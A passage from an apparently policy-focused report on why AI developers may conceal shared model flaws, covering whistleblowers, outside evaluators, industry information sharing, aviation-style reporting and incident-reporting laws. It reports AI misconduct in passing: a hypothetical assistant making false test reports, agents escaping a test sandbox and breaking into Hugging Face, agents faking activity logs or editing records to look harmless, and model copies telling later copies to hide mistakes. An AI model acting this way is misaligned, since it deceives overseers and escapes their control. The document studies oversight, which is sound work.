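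Volunteers maintain much of this software, and a deadline doesn't give them more time to fix it. Anthropic tries to help by suggesting a patch where possible and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The US government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government had oversold the programme, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

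Large AI developers, unlike volunteers, have paid staff to investigate a reported flaw and work on a repair. A deadline suits them better because they may lack a reason to hurry. But it binds them only when someone outside the company has found the flaw and is free to publish it, so Alder faces no deadline if it discovers the false test reports in its own records.

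## Employees and outside testers who could speak

A flaw that Alder finds in its own records will probably become public only if someone who knows about it speaks. The chance that such a flaw is exposed, q, depends mainly on insiders: the developers' staff, their suppliers' staff and the outside testers they let in.

### Counting the people who know

Suppose each person who knows about the flaw has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that n people all stay quiet that year is 0.995ⁿ. The chance that at least one speaks is therefore about 22% with 50 people and about 63% with 200.

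In the earlier example, a developer loses 100 if the flaw is exposed and 30 if it discloses alone, so silence is stable until q, the chance of exposure, reaches 30%. If more than 71 people know about the flaw for a year, each developer would do better to disclose it.

More people know about a flaw when companies share it. If 50 people know at Alder and 50 at Birch, q is about 39%, because one person speaking out at either company can expose both. If the flaw came from a supplier of training data where another 20 people know, q rises to 45%. Alder can limit how many of its own people know, but not how many know at Birch or the supplier.

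The supplier's staff are the greatest threat to the secret, because someone there can name every customer that bought the faulty data. An engineer at Alder may know only about Alder's assistant, and the public will suspect Birch's only if she explains that the same cause affects both.

Keeping the list short also makes a flaw harder to fix. The chemical companies restricted the vinyl chloride results to a few named people, but they weren't trying to fix anything. A developer that wants to repair a flaw has to tell engineers, testers and managers about it.

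### Why the sum can mislead

Nobody has measured the 0.5% leak rate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, 2016) estimated leak rates from three real scandals, the lowest being about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a secret in a year. But Grimes counted about 30,000 people at the US National Security Agency as keepers of its PRISM surveillance programme, and most of them can't have known of it. The rate among people who know the secret must be much higher. How much higher still matters, since at a rate of 0.05%, 200 people would have only a 10% chance of exposing it in a year.

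People also don't decide independently. Suppose that at half of all developers nobody would speak, and at the other half each person has a 1% chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the average chance that at least one of a developer's 200 people speaks falls from 63% to 43%. Adding people to a company where nobody would speak does not change q.

Exposure can even become less likely when more people know of a flaw. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone wants somebody to act but would rather it were someone else. Suppose every employee who knows of a flaw gains 10 if it is exposed, but anyone who speaks loses 5. An employee who speaks is sure of a net gain of 5, while one who stays silent gains 10 if anyone else speaks and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when there is a 50% chance that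 all the others stay silent. If only two people know, each therefore stays silent half the time, and there is a 75% chance that at least one speaks. If 50 people know, there is a 50% chance that the other 49 all stay silent, and the remaining employee is very unlikely to speak, so the chance of exposure drops to about 51%.

Honest people can also support a norm of silence. In *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?*, Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra (2004) argue that honest police officers shield colleagues who do wrong because outside investigators make mistakes and may falsely accuse an honest officer. A general rule of silence makes it harder to punish anyone, so honest officers may prefer it before they know whom the investigators will accuse.

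An engineer at Alder could reason the same way. Suppose there is a 4% chance that investigators will wrongly blame her for a flaw if colleagues talk freely, and a 1% chance if nobody talks. If being blamed would do her 100 units of harm, the norm of silence spares her 3 units on average. She will keep to it as long as the careless colleagues it protects do her less harm than that, however much they harm the public. Staff have less need for such a norm when their developer responds to a failure by looking for its cause instead of someone to blame.

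Dependence can also favour disclosure, because one person's decision to speak may encourage others. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, report that Coxon warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and Coxon had done similar research at OpenAI. People who change employers may recognise the same flaw at two developers. However, Coxon's warning was about the dangers of AI in general, and voicing an opinion is much less risky than revealing a confidential test result.

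### Rewards and reprisals

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the company's own management didn't reveal, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

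Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, but only 14% of those in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs in other ways, such as how many clerks and nurses see the bills.

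In a car-safety case that comes close to a shared failure mode, one engineer exposed a problem at two companies, though they were affiliates and not true rivals. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the company was not properly recalling cars with engines that could fail. Kia used the same engines. Hyundai fired Kim that year. In 2020 the two carmakers agreed to penalties worth up to $210 million, of which they had to pay $81 million in cash. In November 2021 NHTSA gave Kim its first whistleblower award, more than $24 million, which was the maximum 30% of the cash.

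Kim waited five years for the money and could not have been sure he would get it. Suppose an engineer thinks speaking out carries an 80% risk of losing $3 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $2.4 million. A 10% chance of a $24 million award would just offset that loss.

AI developers face much smaller fines under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers get no share of it. Even 30% of that would be only $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt an engineer whose stock in the company is worth millions.

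Those shares are a reason to stay quiet, because an employee who owns part of the company bears part of F, the loss from disclosing alone. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted rank-and-file staff more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that companies that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower. AI developers pay much of their staff's income in shares for ordinary reasons, but this may have the same effect on q.

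### Which disclosures the law protects

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it would not enforce it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

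SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a flaw has to rely on weaker general laws. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

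The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

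The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers the widest group of people, including contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. Since August 2026 it has protected reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025, and people can use it anonymously. The directive also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, but it doesn't protect a report merely because the flaw it describes is dangerous. It is the only one of the three that protects some public disclosures, mainly when officials have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

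| | Who can speak | To whom | Does a lawful but dangerous flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Federal officials, Congress, managers | Yes, if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
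| EU directive | Anyone who learns of it through work, including suppliers' staff | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, and sometimes the public | Only if it breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |

An employee who reported Alder's false test reports would probably get no help from SB 53, since a faulty program rarely causes 50 deaths. The federal bill might protect her if hospitals were running the untested programs. In Europe she would have to argue that Alder had breached a duty under the AI Act, such as the duty of makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Her position would be stronger if she had evidence of a pact between Alder and Birch, because a pact may break competition law. The law therefore gives the least protection to people who could expose parallel silence, which involves no pact.

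On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling anything and wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising concerns. The three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

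Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. SB 53 would do little to protect someone who did take a warning to a non-profit, because it covers reports to officials and managers. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may decide speaking is riskier than they had thought, which would lower q.

### Testers who see several developers at once

Most employees know only their own company's models, but an outside tester may know models from several companies. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out an answer. A tester with this access could notice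 a failure shared by all four companies' models, even if each company had seen it only in its own.

Whether the public hears about a failure that an outside tester finds depends on the tester's contract. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside testers should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had still sought significant control over what testers could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that testers working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the demands for strict control lasted until at least 5 October, and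 that Anthropic's talks with some testers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that testers it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it approves new testers' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

One idea in the talks was to bar testers from working inside more than one developer at a time. That would protect trade secrets but also remove the people best placed to notice a shared flaw. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" between assignments. Long gaps would also make shared flaws harder to notice, because testers would be comparing one developer's current models with their memory of another's old ones.

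The final terms gave testers more freedom than the companies had first wanted. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR; with Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for deception; and with Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings.

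| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Within an agreed scope, for six staff over four months | A handful of models, for six weeks |
| What the developer can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
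| Can the tester reveal that removals affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes the same point about its own agreement. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo's staff can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes it harder for an employee to reach the public through a tester. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo can reveal the refusal.

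OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for testers include time to fix what they find. The delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. This could keep a serious flaw hidden, because developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the committee has no duty to tell Birch.

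### What redactions can hide

METR published its first reports under the new arrangement on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

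In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but published the unwelcome judgement that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Nobody outside the company would have known about that doubt without an outside reader.

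A shared flaw would be harder for an outside tester to disclose fully. Reuters cites a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that the information a tester needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. Suppose METR found that Alder's assistant makes false test reports because of a training method that Birch also uses. Alder could let METR publish the fault but redact the method as a trade secret, leaving customers with no reason to suspect Birch.

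The right to reveal redactions helps a little, because outsiders who learn that a company has removed important evidence may assume that the evidence is bad, as in the unravelling argument. But if developers routinely remove most of the evidence, outsiders can't tell from a notice of redaction whether a company is hiding a danger or protecting a commercial secret.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on testers' private judgement at all. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, so two competent testers could disagree about the same records. Publishing the evidence would let others check their conclusions. This matters less for a simple fault like Alder's, because anyone with the test can repeat it.

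Testers can also have too little access to learn anything worth publishing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect it if they did.

### Who pays the tester

A tester that works for several developers risks more by publishing a flaw they share than by publishing a flaw in one company's model. Suppose it makes a profit of $1 million a year from each of four developers and expects to keep them all for five years. Publishing a flaw in one developer's model would risk $5 million, while publishing a flaw that all four share would risk $20 million. So the tester most likely to discover a shared flaw also has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Irregular was in that position after the 2026 breaches.

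Reputation, on the other hand, gives testers a reason to speak, since nobody will trust a tester after learning that it hid a serious flaw. This deters concealment only if people eventually find out, so the deterrent is weakest when q is low.

Good experimental evidence shows that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers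 changed several things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of payment.

Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took none from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Other testers have closer commercial ties to developers. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

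Refusing fees doesn't make a tester fully independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank examiner can embarrass a bank without losing access, because she doesn't need the bank's permission to examine it. METR does need each developer's permission, so if it exposed a flaw that Anthropic shared with OpenAI, it could lose access to both companies.

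## Reporting shared AI failures to an industry body or a regulator

A developer can report a flaw privately before an employee or outside tester exposes it. It can tell its rivals through an industry body, send a report to a neutral organisation that collects them, or notify a regulator. These channels differ in who learns of the flaw and how well they protect whoever reports it.

### Telling rivals

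The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 deal to share three kinds of information among members only: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to gain access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at acting without human control.

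The Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members shared. The Forum planned to include other developers and to explore channels to governments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published that May, distinguishes sharing from reporting. Sharing is ongoing and voluntary, while reporting means formally notifying a government body after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies would share less if sharing a flaw also triggered a duty to report it. It also argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than compulsory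 reporting does. Companies probably would share less if they feared regulators, but the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping disclosure of near misses voluntary, since regulators might then never hear of them.

The 2026 testing breaches probably fell within the agreement's scope, because all four developers involved were members and the agreement covers both hacking ability and models that act on their own. But the warnings that reached OpenAI and Google came from Irregular, the testing firm. The agreement lets members share such incidents but doesn't require them to.

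### Does sharing among rivals cure concealment?

For some flaws, telling other affected developers provides most of the protection that public disclosure would. If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's assistant, telling the competitor lets both companies block it. Telling the public as well would add little protection and might help attackers. Sharing can also make public disclosure easier, because companies that know they have the same flaw can announce it together, so neither has to go first.

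For other flaws, sharing makes concealment easier. With a 20% chance of exposure, Alder and Birch would both rather disclose the false test reports together than stay silent. But if they quietly shared a repair, new products would no longer have the fault, and the chance of exposure might drop to 5%. Silence would then cost each company only 5 on average, so both would prefer it, and existing customers would be left with the faulty product.

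The agreement could also stop a member from disclosing another member's flaw. Members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. The list doesn't include warning a rival's customers. If Birch told Alder in confidence about a flaw in its assistant, Alder could fix the same flaw in its own assistant but might not be free to say that Birch's had it too.

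Regular meetings also give competitors a chance to agree to stay silent, as the carmakers' trade association showed. Nobody has produced evidence that the Forum's members have done this, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because only members see what they exchange.

### A neutral collector: the example of aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

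The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any safety problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the person who sent it. They then return the part of the form with the person's name on it and keep no copy. The rest goes into a public database, and NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can act on them.

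Reporting also gives pilots some protection from punishment. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they reported it to NASA within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources, but it can't use the NASA report.

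The system has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 a year in recent years. This suggests that the fear of getting too many reports need not rule out a broad system, provided it has enough staff to read them. The numbers don't show how common each danger is, because people choose what to report and some report mainly to get the protection.

The European Union combines compulsory and voluntary reporting in aviation. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of event, such as near collisions, within 72 hours, and failing to do so is an offence. Their employer normally has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. Anyone may report other dangers voluntarily, which helps to catch early signs of problems that the list doesn't cover. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes that they report,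 but the protection doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

AI has no such collector. The nearest equivalents are public registries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, catalogues 487 records of failures, attacks and security tests involving AI agents, and in 380 of them the agent itself took the harmful or unsafe action. Because the registry draws on disclosures, it can help developers avoid repeating known failures, but it won't include a failure that every developer has kept secret.

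NASA's system would be hard to copy because it protects individuals from the FAA, whereas an engineer at Alder mainly fears their employer. Removing names would also hide a developer less well than it hides a pilot, because a report about a near miss could come from any of several hundred thousand pilots, while a report about a leading coding assistant could concern only a handful of companies.

However, a neutral collector could be the first to learn that two companies share a flaw. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed "information escrows", in which a third party holds an allegation until someone else makes a matching one. Suppose Alder and Birch could each deposit a report that the collector would publish only if both had done so. With a 20% chance of exposure, Alder loses 20 if it deposits nothing. If it deposits, it loses 15 when Birch does the same and 20 when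 Birch doesn't. Depositing therefore never leaves either company worse off.

An escrow, like the FDA's same-day drug warnings, helps only companies that would rather disclose together than stay silent, so with a 10% chance of exposure, neither company would deposit a report. An escrow would also work poorly for urgent dangers, because the collector might hold one company's report for months while users remained at risk.

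### What AI laws require

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same Office of Emergency Services website as developers.

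The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As developers find ways to train capable models with less computing, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. Developers may report incidents with smaller models but don't have to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make detailed rules, which could matter more than the deadline.

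The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Many developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply. The code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A separate article of the Act covers AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed its requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026).

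Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Most other governments require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for duties to report serious AI incidents and most often found no rule. Where one existed, it usually named a body to report to but left the type of incident, the deadline or both undefined.

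The United States had no federal law of this kind in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who visited both Alder and Birch could find a shared flaw that neither had reported.

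### Would the 2026 breaches have been reportable?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was physically injured in the break-ins, and the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

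In the fourth and last kind, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They thought the test might not count as designed to provoke deception, because it measured hacking skill. But they couldn't tell whether the models had hidden anything from OpenAI, and they doubted that an incident with little damage showed a higher catastrophic risk.

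State officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but the question about catastrophic risk remains open.

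The other breaches fit SB 53's definition less well, because it counts only deception aimed at the model's developer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that Anthropic found no concealment in its Irregular incidents. In the UK institute's test, an agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it was deceiving the maintainer of a software project.

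Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026 and concluded that nearly all of them appeared to fall outside SB 53, though they left the legal question to others. The incident that comes closest to the law's definition may be one that hurt no outsider. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes telling later copies to conceal mistakes, and the later copies often obeyed. The model was deceiving its developer during training, not in a test meant to provoke deception. But it would be hard to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

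Earlier drafts of these laws defined safety incidents more broadly. Under both AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and the original RAISE Act, an incident could include a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Companies could still have disputed the risk, but they could not have avoided reporting just because the model had been open about its actions. New York later replaced its definition with California's narrower one, which Illinois also uses.

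*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A duty to report such conduct would probably cover several of the 2026 break-ins, but it would not cover Alder's false test reports or most other flaws that have not yet made headlines.

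Under EU law, whether a developer must report an incident depends on whether the model was on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model's release and the main model involved was unreleased. He contrasts this with aviation, where investigators examine accidents on test flights too. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, likewise concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

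The EU rules have had some effect. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a disused German wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 messages there. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, had found the takeover. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had been in contact about another incident, known as RubyGems, but had filed no formal report. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before companies have to report it. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

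### How broad should the duty be?

The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, tied to concrete harms. It argues that vague or broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial reports and lead companies to interpret the rules differently. Arnold and Llerena want a wider duty that covers unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of dangerous abilities, even if nobody has been hurt. They argue that one purpose of a report is to help officials find out whether an incident reveals a serious risk, so the law shouldn't require developers to decide that before they report.

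Arnold and Llerena have the better argument when flaws are shared. As with the antidepressant trials, one company's near miss may look minor until a regulator sees the same thing at three others. The Forum is right to worry about volume, but a law can reduce it by requiring a brief notice first and details only when officials request them, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

Whether officials recognize a shared failure also depends on what the reports contain. If Anthropic and Google had each sent California a short statement that a model had reached the internet during a test, officials might have seen two unrelated accidents. Naming the testing firm in both statements would have shown the connection. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. Their answers included the agent's tools, its memory and the outside components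 it depends on. The researchers list how to tell whether an incident would recur in other systems as an open problem. They also warn that attackers might target the reports to find unrepaired flaws.

### Who hears about a report

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, not the public. California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they don't have to, and the law doesn't list other developers or the public as recipients. Journalists can't obtain the reports through the state's public-records law.

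The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. If the state's interpretation of the Hugging Face incident is typical, that summary may contain little. Even a fuller summary would not help Birch much, because a yearly total would not identify the cause of Alder's failure and might arrive many months after it.

The EU AI Act's reporting rule doesn't require the AI Office to warn other developers, but the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that agree to protect it.

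| | Who receives the report | What it covers | Who learns of it later | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Rival developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, all voluntary | Members only | Confidentiality and limits on how members use it |
| NASA's aviation system | A neutral agency | Any safety problem, voluntary | Regulators, airlines and the public, without names | Anonymity, and no FAA penalty for most honest mistakes |
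| SB 53 | A state agency | Critical safety incidents, compulsory | Officials; the public gets yearly totals | Exemption from public-records requests |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Serious incidents, compulsory | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules | Confidentiality rules |

Alder could therefore obey all these AI laws while Birch's customers remained at risk. American drug regulators, by contrast, can write to every maker of a class of drugs on the same day. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should have the power to warn companies exposed to a flaw and, where appropriate, the public.

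Requiring officials to warn others about a reported flaw might discourage companies from reporting if the warning exposed their secrets or embarrassed them alone. Officials could limit both effects by sending every developer the test that reveals the flaw, without naming the company that reported it or describing how it trains its models. If officials later told the public, they could name every affected product at once, so that the company would not be penalized for reporting first.

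### The antitrust obstacle

Developers say competition law makes them nervous about sharing information with rivals. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, but judge most by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. This approach is called the rule of reason.

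*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing and the exchange of incidents, near misses and safety methods among the collaborations that would reduce risk. Most of these could probably survive antitrust law's rule of reason, but legal uncertainty can still deter companies. Felstead considers an agreement to pause development legally riskier, because a court could see it as rivals agreeing to limit what they sell.

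Alder and Birch should be fairly safe exchanging the test that exposes the false reports and a method of repair. Sharing prices or launch dates, or agreeing that neither will advertise its repair, would be much riskier. Developers therefore have more legal room to share what a rival needs to fix a flaw than to agree to hide it.

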